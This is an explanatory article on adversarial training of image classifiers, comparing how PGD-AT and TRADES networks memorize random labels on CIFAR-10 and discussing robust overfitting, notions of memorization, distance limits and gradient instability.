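# Memorization of random labels and robust overfitting in adversarial training

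## Adversarial training and the meanings of memorization

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the right answer even when somebody has tampered slightly with the picture. It alters each training picture to make the classifier's error as large as possible, within a fixed limit, and then trains the classifier on the altered copy. Late in training, the classifier often gets worse at resisting attacks on new pictures while it still improves on the training pictures, a well-known weakness called robust overfitting. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on random labels and found that those trained with one standard method memorized the labels, while those trained with another did not. They then argued that robust overfitting comes from memorizing ordinary labels. How far that argument holds depends partly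 on what "memorizing" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

### The attack and the training objective

The classifier in these studies is a neural network, f, with adjustable weights θ. It takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Of these images, 50,000 are for training. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers.

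An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit called the perturbation budget, ε, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person hardly notices changes this small, but thousands of them can all push the network's answer in the same direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A simple one-step attack with a budget larger than 8/255 cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

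The same work cast adversarial training as a min–max problem:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ ( max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f(x′), yᵢ) )

Here yᵢ is the label of training image i, S(xᵢ) is the set of all images within the budget around xᵢ, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The inner maximization searches for the permitted version of the image with the highest loss, and the outer minimization changes the weights to reduce that loss. If the highest loss is low, the loss on every other permitted version is low too.

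The usual loss is cross-entropy, computed against a one-hot label, which puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others. Cross-entropy then reduces to −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.9 it is 0.11 and at 0.99 it is 0.01. It reaches zero only at p = 1, so raising p still lowers the loss long after the network ranks the labelled class first.

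Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step several times:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) )

The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. For each of the image's 3,072 values, it shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction and discards the size, which makes sense because each value has its own limit, so moving one less doesn't let another move more. The step size α, typically 2/255, sets how far each value moves. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the budget back to the edge of the budget.

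Take a colour value of 120 in the original image, which may therefore range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 127 and the gradient there is positive. The step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient has turned negative by the next step, the value goes down to 126. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps in training on CIFAR-10, and Yinpeng Dong and colleagues took ten. (PGD sometimes ends on an image that the network still classifies correctly. The literature calls the result an adversarial example all the same.)

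After the attack, the network gets an ordinary training update computed on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, guarantees that for smooth functions such an update also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD rarely misses a perturbation with much higher loss, at least among those that gradients can find. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

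"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" showed experimentally that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary, while a robust one has to do this for the whole box of points within ε of the image, so its boundary has to bend around the boxes. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted the same class for every input when trained with PGD.

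### Two losses

PGD-AT is the direct version of the min–max problem. For one image its loss has a single term:

max over x′ in S(x) of CE(f(x′), y)

where CE is cross-entropy. The label enters twice, once when the attack looks for the most damaging image and again when training corrects the network on it. The clean image never appears in the loss except as the centre of the box.

Hongyang Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the main alternative, TRADES. In the form that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues use, its loss for one image is

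CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The cross-entropy term is the ordinary training loss, which compares the network's prediction on the clean image with the label. The KL term penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the clean and altered images. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The penalty's weight is β, which was 6 in the Tsinghua experiments.

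The TRADES penalty compares the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images, without using labels. If the network classifies a picture of a cat as a ship, and its predicted probabilities stay the same under every permitted change to the image, the penalty is zero. Labels affect the penalty only indirectly, through the cross-entropy term, which trains the network's predictions on clean images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues pointed out that unlabelled images can therefore help to estimate the penalty. The absence of labels also changes the attack, because the gradient is zero at the clean image, where the two predictions coincide. PGD would have no direction to move in from there, so TRADES starts the search from a tiny random displacement.

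The penalty reduces ordinary accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Those last figures measure two kinds of accuracy. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into errors on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack and errors on images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a permitted change can push them across. In their example of how much the two accuracies can differ, a line is divided into stripes of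 width ε with alternating labels. The best ordinary classifier labels every point correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero, because a permitted change can always move a point into a neighboring stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere scores 50% on both.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so the measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD but 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Many later studies therefore report accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. For one network that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained with PGD-AT, robust accuracy was 52.6% against ten-step PGD and 47.7% against AutoAttack.

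The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. A network that withstands the attack on every training image but on only half of the test images has a gap of 50 percentage points.

### The random-label test

The experiment that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues carried over to adversarial training comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks without adversarial training, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with every label drawn at random from the classes. They kept the random labels fixed throughout training and did not retune the settings. The networks were a small version of Inception, the older AlexNet, and plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no built-in structure for images.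 With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the networks reached these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

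With random labels, test accuracy is necessarily at chance level for ten classes. Surprisingly, the networks fitted the 50,000 random training labels almost perfectly, and this took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. At least one network, AlexNet with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), did not converge on random labels.

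The random draw has to include the true class, so about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images keep their correct label by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that if the draw left out the true class, the label "ship" would reveal that the picture does not show a ship, and a network could exploit that across many pictures. With a uniform draw over all classes, the picture contains no information about its label, so a network can fit the label only by memorizing it.

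The test separates capacity from generalization, which older theory had linked. Capacity is, roughly, how flexibly a class of models can fit any training sample, and generalization is how well performance on the training set carries over to new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical learning theory proves that if a class of models has low enough capacity for the amount of data, training error is probably close to true error for every model in the class at once. That would have explained good test results if neural networks had low capacity. But the two Inception runs used the same architecture, number of weights and optimizer, and differed only in their labels. Training accuracy was the same, while test accuracy fell from 86% to 10%. Capacity cannot account for this difference because it was identical in both runs.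 Ten years later, there is still no agreed explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the newer explanations, which credit training with a preference for "simple" solutions, lack a theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to generalization.

Fitting random labels also differs from filling in a lookup table. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets needed wider networks, as expected. But the network learned each image's label in fewer passes when the subset was larger, even though the labels were unrelated, and Attri and Guth do not know why.

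### Three meanings of memorization

In the random-label test, memorization means fitting labels that have no relation to the images. The test mostly shows what a network and its training method can do when there is nothing else to learn, and leaves open what the same network does with true labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), which defines memorization as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, found that networks trained on real data learn simple shared patterns first. They also seem to retain a good deal about individual images. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on the true ImageNet labels and also gave each image a random label. A single added layer could recover about 70% of the random labels from the network's internal features. Suppressing this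 ability improved test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but reduced it on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, so more memorization is not always worse.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the word a definition for single examples. Train many networks on the full training set and record how often they classify example i correctly. Then remove example i, train again, and record how often the new networks get it right:

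mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

Feldman counts a label as memorized when this score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. This means the network fits the example even though it is "hard to predict based on the rest of the dataset". The score's average over examples and possible training sets equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so the Inception figures above correspond to an average score of roughly 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random labels.

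Leave-one-out memorization can be useful. If a training set contains one photograph of a rare kind of bird, a network has to memorize it to have any chance of recognizing another bird of that kind, and a single photograph isn't enough to distinguish a rare kind from a freak or a labelling error. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores from thousands of training runs on random subsets of the data. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing equally many examples at random, although the high scorers included mislabelled images as well as unusual ones. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticize research on the subject for repeatedly treating those two groups as one. The score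 can also be low for an image the network has retained, because removing one of two near-duplicates from the training set changes little. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports near-duplicates in CIFAR-10.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues use "memorization" in another sense in discussing robust overfitting. They say a network memorizes one-hot labels when it pushes its probability for the labelled class towards 1 on adversarial examples because the target is 1. This sense concerns confidence, which can rise even when accuracy and agreement between networks do not. When Attri and Guth trained twenty networks on the same random labels, the networks agreed on the training images but increasingly disagreed on unseen ones. Each network also grew more confident in its predictions on the unseen images, while its accuracy on them stayed near chance.

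A training example can be memorized in one sense and not in another, as an invented case shows. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, all ordinary except one dog that looks very much like a cat. A small network trained on the true labels gives the ordinary pictures a probability of 0.99 for the right class, close to their one-hot labels. If any one of them is removed and the network is retrained, it still classifies that picture correctly, so the leave-one-out score of these pictures is about zero. The odd dog gets a probability of only 0.55 for "dog", which is enough to be correct, but every network retrained without that picture classifies it as a cat. Its leave-one-out score is therefore 1, despite the low confidence. If a coin toss decides every label instead, about 500 labels will be wrong, and the small network, which could fit one exception, cannot fit them.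 A bigger network might fit all 1,000 and still, if training stops early enough, give none of them a probability above 0.6.

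## Can a network memorize adversarial examples with random labels?

When labels are random, neighbouring images mostly have different labels, so a robust decision boundary has to pass between the boxes of allowed perturbations around them with no pattern to follow. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found that a network can learn such a boundary, but with only one of the two training methods they tested.

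### TRADES succeeds and PGD-AT fails

The network was a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and about 36.5 million weights. The Tsinghua group trained it on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn uniformly from the ten classes. Both methods used ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and β was 6 for TRADES. To measure robust accuracy, the group attacked both kinds of network by maximizing cross-entropy. The main runs used none of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

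With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% natural and robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, PGD-AT failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.80% natural and 99.55% robust training accuracy. On the test set, this TRADES network reached 9.79% natural and 0.15% robust accuracy.

The 9.79% accuracy is at chance level, but the 0.15% accuracy under attack is far below it. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would score 10% with or without the attack. The attack made the network misclassify more than 98% of the test images it had got right by chance. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, but almost none of that resistance carried over to new images.

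The TRADES run shows that this architecture has at least one setting of its weights that gives nearly all 50,000 images their random labels and keeps those labels under a ten-step attack. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain why PGD-AT failed with the same network, images and budget. The weights TRADES found would also give high accuracy on the attacked images that PGD-AT trains on, but PGD-AT doesn't reach them or any others as good. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient instability, meaning that the training gradient changes a lot after a tiny change in the weights.

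### Other data, networks and attacks

The contrast between the methods held in every variation the group tried at ordinary budgets. PGD-AT failed and TRADES converged on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, although TRADES stopped short of 100% on SVHN. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with two other architectures, a deep layer aggregation network and the smaller DenseNet-121, which can need more passes through the data. It also happened when the budget limited the overall size of the change (its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares) to 1.0, instead of limiting each colour value separately. TRADES still fitted random labels when the group doubled the usual budget to 16/255.

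Even without an attacker, how well a network fits noisy labels can depend on how it is trained. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), multilayer perceptrons trained with plain stochastic gradient descent fitted all their training labels at every noise rate. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, they still fell slightly short after 400 passes through the training data when 80% or 100% of the labels were noise. PGD-AT's failure is much larger, but it isn't surprising in principle that one training procedure finds a solution that another misses.

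### Regularizers weaken robust memorization

Regularizers are changes to training that discourage overfitting. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tried three of them with TRADES: data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the images; weight decay; and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. They concluded that the three do not significantly affect a network's ability to memorize adversarial examples with random labels. Their own figures, in percent, fit that conclusion only in part:

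| Regularizers | True labels, robust training | True labels, robust test | Random labels, natural training | Random labels, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 | 37.47 | 99.80 | 99.55 |
| Weight decay | 99.53 | 38.94 | 99.84 | 99.53 |
| Dropout | 99.40 | 39.86 | 99.15 | 92.23 |
| Augmentation | 97.03 | 45.37 | 99.36 | 86.10 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20 | 41.64 | 99.38 | 81.57 |
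| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28 | 49.16 | 99.25 | 69.62 |

The conclusion holds for clean images, because natural training accuracy with random labels stays above 99% in every row. But augmentation and weight decay together reduce robust training accuracy by 30 points with random labels, compared with only 2.4 points with true labels. Weight decay alone barely changes robust training accuracy, but adding it to augmentation more than doubles the drop caused by augmentation alone.

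Augmentation probably hurts because it multiplies the points to memorize. The usual recipe shifts a CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels in each direction and may mirror it, which gives 162 possible versions of each image. The network has to fit the same random label to all of them, and throughout the box of allowed perturbations around each one. With true labels, the extra versions help because a shifted or mirrored image of a cat still shows a cat.

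Even so, 69.62% is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The regularizers make robust memorization much harder but leave most of it intact, so "not significantly" understates their effect. Becker and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training with mixup, a regularizer that blends pairs of images and their labels. With stronger blending, the network could recover fewer of the random labels, but it still recovered a substantial share at the strongest setting.

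In the true-label columns, the network withstands the attack on 37% of test images without any regularizer, and the best combination of regularizers adds 12 percentage points. The regularizers therefore help, but they can't fully explain why the network does better than chance on new images under attack.

### Partly random labels

In real data sets, only some of the labels are wrong, so the Tsinghua group also varied the share of randomized labels from 0% to 100%. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate until training stopped converging. At each rate where the network did learn, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy labels. As in ordinary training, the network first learned the patterns that many images share and later the exceptions. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that both kinds of learning occur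 in a simplified network, which learns the useful feature and also memorizes noise in a small unlearnable subset.

PGD-AT failed at 80% noise, even though the labels still carried information about the true classes. If the replacement labels come from all ten classes, about 28% of the images keep their correct label, and each wrong label appears on only about 8% of the images in a class. "Cat" is still by far the most common label on pictures of cats. However, these runs used augmentation and weight decay, the combination that most weakened robust memorization in the table above, so the noise level at which PGD-AT fails may depend partly on these regularizers.

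Other work suggests, in contrast, that adversarial training leaves some noisy labels unlearned. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained without attacks classified 99.98% of its clean training images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 97.23% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and to 86.03% with a budget of 1.0. The paper argues that robust training avoids memorizing some of the label noise, and that this also lowers test accuracy.

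The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the details of training. A network trained with TRADES fitted entirely random labels at the same nominal ℓ2 budget of 1.0, so an attack of that size doesn't by itself stop a network from memorizing them. The networks and training recipes differed, and the regularizer table shows how much the recipe can matter. The ResNet-50's incomplete fit is therefore a result of that training run and doesn't establish a limit on adversarial training in general.

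### How far apart the images must be

Some sets of labels are impossible for any classifier to fit robustly. If two images have different labels and no colour value differs between them by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them lies within ε of both. A classifier can give that halfway image only one label, so an attacker can use it to make the classifier fail on at least one of the two originals.

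A network can fit two images with different labels under adversarial training only if the images are more than 2ε apart, where distance is the largest difference in any single colour value. At a budget of ε = 8/255, the distance must exceed 16/255, or 0.063. At 32/255, it must exceed 64/255, or 0.251. These are mild requirements for images with 3,072 values, because only one value has to differ by that much.

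If every differently labelled pair meets the condition, a robust classifier for the training set exists, namely one that copies the label of the nearest training image. An attacker who moves an image by at most ε leaves it within ε of its original, while every image with another label is more than ε away. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a version of this for whole distributions, using a classifier that compares an input's distance to each class.

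They also measured the distances in real data. For each training image they found the nearest one with a different label, first with the original labels and then with random ones. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each smallest distance converts exactly into 255ths. The last column follows from the condition above:

| Data and labels | Smallest distance | In 255ths | Average distance to nearest | Budget must be below |
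|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.212 | 54 | 0.479 | 27/255 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.125 | 32 | 0.476 | 16/255 |
| SVHN, original | 0.094 | 24 | 0.264 | 12/255 |
| SVHN, random | 0.012 | 3 | 0.259 | 1.5/255 |

The original SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two of them are identical but labelled 1 and 5, so no network could fit both, even without an attack.

Random labels reduce the smallest distance between differently labeled images because they often assign different labels to near-duplicates. Two nearly identical photographs of the same truck don't affect this distance while both are labeled "truck", but labels drawn uniformly from ten classes will differ nine times out of ten. In a subset of ImageNet that Yang and colleagues also examined, exact duplicates reduced the smallest distance to zero. The average distances hardly change, though, so random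 labels create a limited number of very close pairs and leave the typical image about as far from differently labeled images as before.

These distances fit the Tsinghua results well up to 16/255. At 8/255, random CIFAR-10 labels easily satisfy the condition, so PGD-AT failed at a task that was possible. At 16/255, the closest pair in the random draw of Yang and colleagues is exactly at the limit. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used a different draw, but one or a few such pairs would barely affect the accuracy of a network trained on 50,000 images. On SVHN, a random labelling like the measured one rules out a perfect score at 8/255. This may be partly why TRADES stopped short of 100% there, though the smallest distance doesn't show how many images are in conflict.

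### Was the failure at 32/255 inevitable?

At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy on random labels. Training on true labels also fell short of 100%, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues took as a sign that gradient instability was again the cause. With true labels at 64/255, PGD-AT did not converge and TRADES reached about 50%.

A calculation from the distances in the table suggests a second explanation, which the Tsinghua paper does not claim. At a budget of 32/255, images with different labels must be more than 64/255 apart, but the closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is only 54/255 apart with the original labels and 32/255 apart with the random labels that were measured. No classifier can therefore reach 100% with either set of labels, however well it is trained, so falling short of 100% at this budget is not evidence of gradient instability.

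A large shortfall is harder to explain this way, because it would take many separate conflicts. The average CIFAR-10 image is about 0.48 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour, nearly twice the 0.251 needed to rule out a conflict at a perturbation budget ε of 32/255. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives a method for counting the unavoidable errors with two classes. It links every two images from opposite classes that are within 2ε of each other, then selects as many links as possible without using any image twice. Each selected link forces one error. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for general distributions.

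The rule against using an image twice matters because counting every image that has a close neighbour can greatly exaggerate how many a classifier must get wrong. A plain mid-grey picture, for instance, is within 128/255 of every possible image, because no colour value is further than that from the middle of the scale. At a budget of 64/255, it would conflict with every image of another class, but a classifier could avoid all those conflicts by misclassifying only the grey picture.

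The 2019 optimal-transport study applied its count to two CIFAR-10 classes with 2,000 training images each. Under the limit on single colour values, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under the ℓ2 limit, adversarial training did worse than the theoretical minimum and stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5, although it would take a much larger budget to reduce the best possible accuracy to guessing. Training can therefore fail even when a good robust classifier exists. The experiment used true labels and only two classes, but it makes optimization the likelier cause of a large failure at 32/255.

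The case for infeasibility is stronger at 64/255. The required distance there is 0.502, which is more than the average distance of 0.479, so conflicts must be common. It is unclear how many errors they force without the kind of count just described, so the 50% that TRADES reached could be due to poor training, unavoidable conflicts or both.

### How large the network must be

A classifier that looks up the nearest training image has to store the whole training set, and its existence doesn't show that a network of ordinary size could do the same. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out bounds on the number of weights that a network needs to memorize any N points in d dimensions robustly. The bounds depend on the robustness ratio:

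ρ = ε ÷ (half the smallest distance between differently labelled points)

At ρ = 0 the network only has to get the points themselves right. At ρ = 1 the regions around the closest two points touch, and no continuous function can label both correctly. For distances in the ℓ2 norm, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of weights has these bounds:

necessary: (ρ² · min(N, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √N

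sufficient, for ρ above 1/(5√d): N · d² · ρ⁴

When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N weights are enough, not counting those attached to the inputs, and robust memorization needs no more weights than ordinary memorization. Between the two thresholds, N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) weights are enough if the network is allowed to fail on an arbitrarily small part of each region.

The first term of the necessary number comes from the network's first layer. Suppose one point lies at the origin, one lies at distance 1 along each of the d axes, and the origin has a different label from the rest. If the first layer has m units, fewer than d, it discards some directions, and the network gives the same output for two inputs that differ only along a discarded direction. A robust network must therefore have no such pair with one input within ε of the origin and the other within ε of an axis point. The differences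 between these inputs fill a ball of radius 2ε around each axis point, and 2ε equals ρ because the smallest distance between points is 1. The subspace of discarded directions has to miss all these balls. But it always passes within √(m/d) of at least one axis point, so ρ can be at most √(m/d), and m must be at least ρ²d.

The sufficient number comes from the reverse idea. A network can first project the data into fewer dimensions, which brings the points closer together while the regions around them may keep their size. The smaller ρ is, the more dimensions the network can drop before regions with different labels overlap. When ρ is small, the first layer can be very narrow, and Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) that the width then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points.

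CIFAR-10 falls outside that easy range. With N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the small-ratio results apply only up to about ρ = 0.004, but random labels at a budget of 8/255 give ρ = 0.5, based on the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured. That distance is the largest difference in any single colour value. For distances measured this way, Kim and colleagues proved that the hardest data sets need a first layer of at least ρ²d units for ρ up to 0.5, which is 768 units at ρ = 0.5. Above 0.5, the minimum jumps to d, or 3,072 units.

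At an ℓ2 ratio of 0.5, the necessary number of weights is about 2.4 million and the sufficient number is about 30 billion, before the omitted factors are included. The WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million, which is between the two. The comparison is loose because the theorems concern fully connected networks, and the lower bound describes the worst possible arrangement of points, which photographs may not resemble. The theory doesn't settle whether a network of this size can memorize random CIFAR-10 labels robustly, but the TRADES run is evidence that it can, at least against ten-step PGD.

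## Why TRADES fits random labels and PGD-AT does not

The WRN-28-10 fit random labels under attack when trained with TRADES, so it has the capacity to do so. PGD-AT fails because its training doesn't converge to suitable weights.

General theory is compatible with this. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that a class of models that can robustly fit any labelling of any n well-separated points with d input values each needs a VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) of at least the order of n × d. Ordinary fitting needs only about n log n. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. A deep network's VC dimension can reach the order of layers times weights, which is about a billion for the WRN-28-10, so the bound doesn't rule this network out.

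### What failed to rescue PGD-AT

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with random labels, changing one part of the training at a time. They tried two larger networks, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16. They replaced the ten-step attack with a single-step attack, both in its plain form and in a faster variant that starts from a random point. They also tried three optimizers (SGD with momentum, SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam), two learning rate decay schedules, and initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. PGD-AT did not converge in any of these runs.

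Only the perturbation budget affected whether PGD-AT converged on random labels. Training converged at 1/255 and failed at 2/255 and above. At a budget of zero, PGD-AT is ordinary training, which memorizes random labels easily, so it had to succeed at some small budget. But 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual budget, and with true labels PGD-AT reaches almost 100% robust training accuracy at the full 8/255. An explanation therefore has to account for why the combination of random labels and a modest attack prevents convergence when neither does so alone.

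### Splitting the loss

Since no other setting helped, the Tsinghua group looked for the cause in the loss function. The PGD-AT loss can take the same form as the TRADES loss, a clean term plus a second term:

CE(f(x′), y) = CE(f(x), y) + R

Here x′ is the attacked image and R, which takes the place of TRADES's KL penalty, is the extra cross-entropy that the attack causes. The group then measured the gradient of each term in both losses with respect to the weights, because the gradient's size shows how strongly that term affects training.

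At the start of TRADES training, the gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the clean term, but it later became larger. The network therefore memorized the clean images first and then became robust to perturbations of them. During the first 25 passes through the data, natural training accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not. In PGD-AT, the second term of the loss mattered from the beginning. Throughout the first 1,000 updates, its gradient was larger relative to the clean gradient than the KL term's was in TRADES.

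Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that the problem is the instability of the second term. Its size alone need not be harmful, since a large second term evidently does no harm on true labels.

### How far the gradient can jump

Their Theorem 1 limits how much the PGD-AT gradient can change between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Write L(x, θ) for the cross-entropy on image x and J(θ) for the highest cross-entropy within the budget around x. All gradients here are with respect to the weights. The theorem assumes that there is a constant K such that, for every permitted x′ and every θ,

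‖∇L(x′, θ) − ∇L(x, θ)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

So K is the fastest rate at which the training gradient can change as the image changes. The proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of J at θ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. That image lies within ε of x, so ∇J(θ) differs from the clean gradient ∇L(x, θ) by at most εK.
2. The path from ∇J(θ₁) to ∇J(θ₂) can go through the two clean gradients. The leg from ∇J(θ₁) to the clean gradient at θ₁ has length at most εK, and so does the leg from the clean gradient at θ₂ to ∇J(θ₂).
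3. The direct distance can't exceed the length of the whole path, which gives

‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(x, θ₁) − ∇L(x, θ₂)‖ + 2εK

As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the clean term on the right shrinks towards zero, at least for networks with many more weights than they need, but 2εK stays the same. The PGD-AT gradient may therefore jump after an arbitrarily small change in the weights. This happens when the worst-case image switches from one part of the box of permitted changes to another.

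Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) had already proved a bound with the same jump term in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They also assumed that the clean gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights change, an assumption Theorem 1 does not need.

Recent theory uses such a term to bound the gap between training and test performance. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), which studies decentralized training, and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, adversarial training satisfies the usual smoothness conditions only up to an extra term that depends on the perturbation. These bounds don't address whether PGD-AT can fit random labels.

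### An example with one weight

Take a classifier with a single input x and a single weight w, which gives the class +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). Its loss is the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy:

L = ln(1 + exp(−ywx))

When w is close to zero, the gradient with respect to w is about −yx/2. Let x = 0.5, y = +1 and ε = 0.1, so the attacker can choose any input from 0.4 to 0.6. The attacker chooses 0.6 if w is slightly negative, because a larger input then increases the loss, and 0.4 if w is slightly positive.

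| | w just below 0 | w just above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case input | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| PGD-AT gradient | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Clean gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient of the TRADES penalty | 0 | 0 |

The PGD-AT gradient jumps by 0.1 as w crosses zero, from 0.05 on one side of the clean gradient to 0.05 on the other. Near w = 0, the PGD-AT gradient is −1/2 times the chosen input, so K is 1/2 and the theorem's bound, 2εK, is also 0.1. Since the jump reaches this bound, no smaller bound could hold in general.

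At w = 0 the classifier gives every input a probability of 0.5, so no attack can change its prediction and the TRADES penalty is zero. For small w the penalty is about w²ε²/8, or w²/800. Its gradient is about w/400, which shrinks to zero as w approaches 0 from either side, without a jump.

### Measured instability

Theorem 1 is an upper bound. It permits jumps of up to 2εK but doesn't show that a real network makes them or that TRADES is steadier. For TRADES, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues derive a bound with the jump term 2βεK′, where K′ limits the gradient of the KL penalty. With β = 6, this term is 12εK′. They note that the two bounds can't be compared because the relationship between K′ and K is unknown.

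The evidence for a difference between the methods therefore comes from measurements. The group moved an untrained network's weights a short way in a random direction, reran the attack at each new position, and recorded how much the training gradient had changed, averaged over the data. Even small moves changed the PGD-AT gradient abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more gradually. The cosine similarity between the old and new gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, showed the same pattern. During training, the cosine similarity between gradients on the same data from one pass to the next was also lower for PGD-AT than for TRADES.

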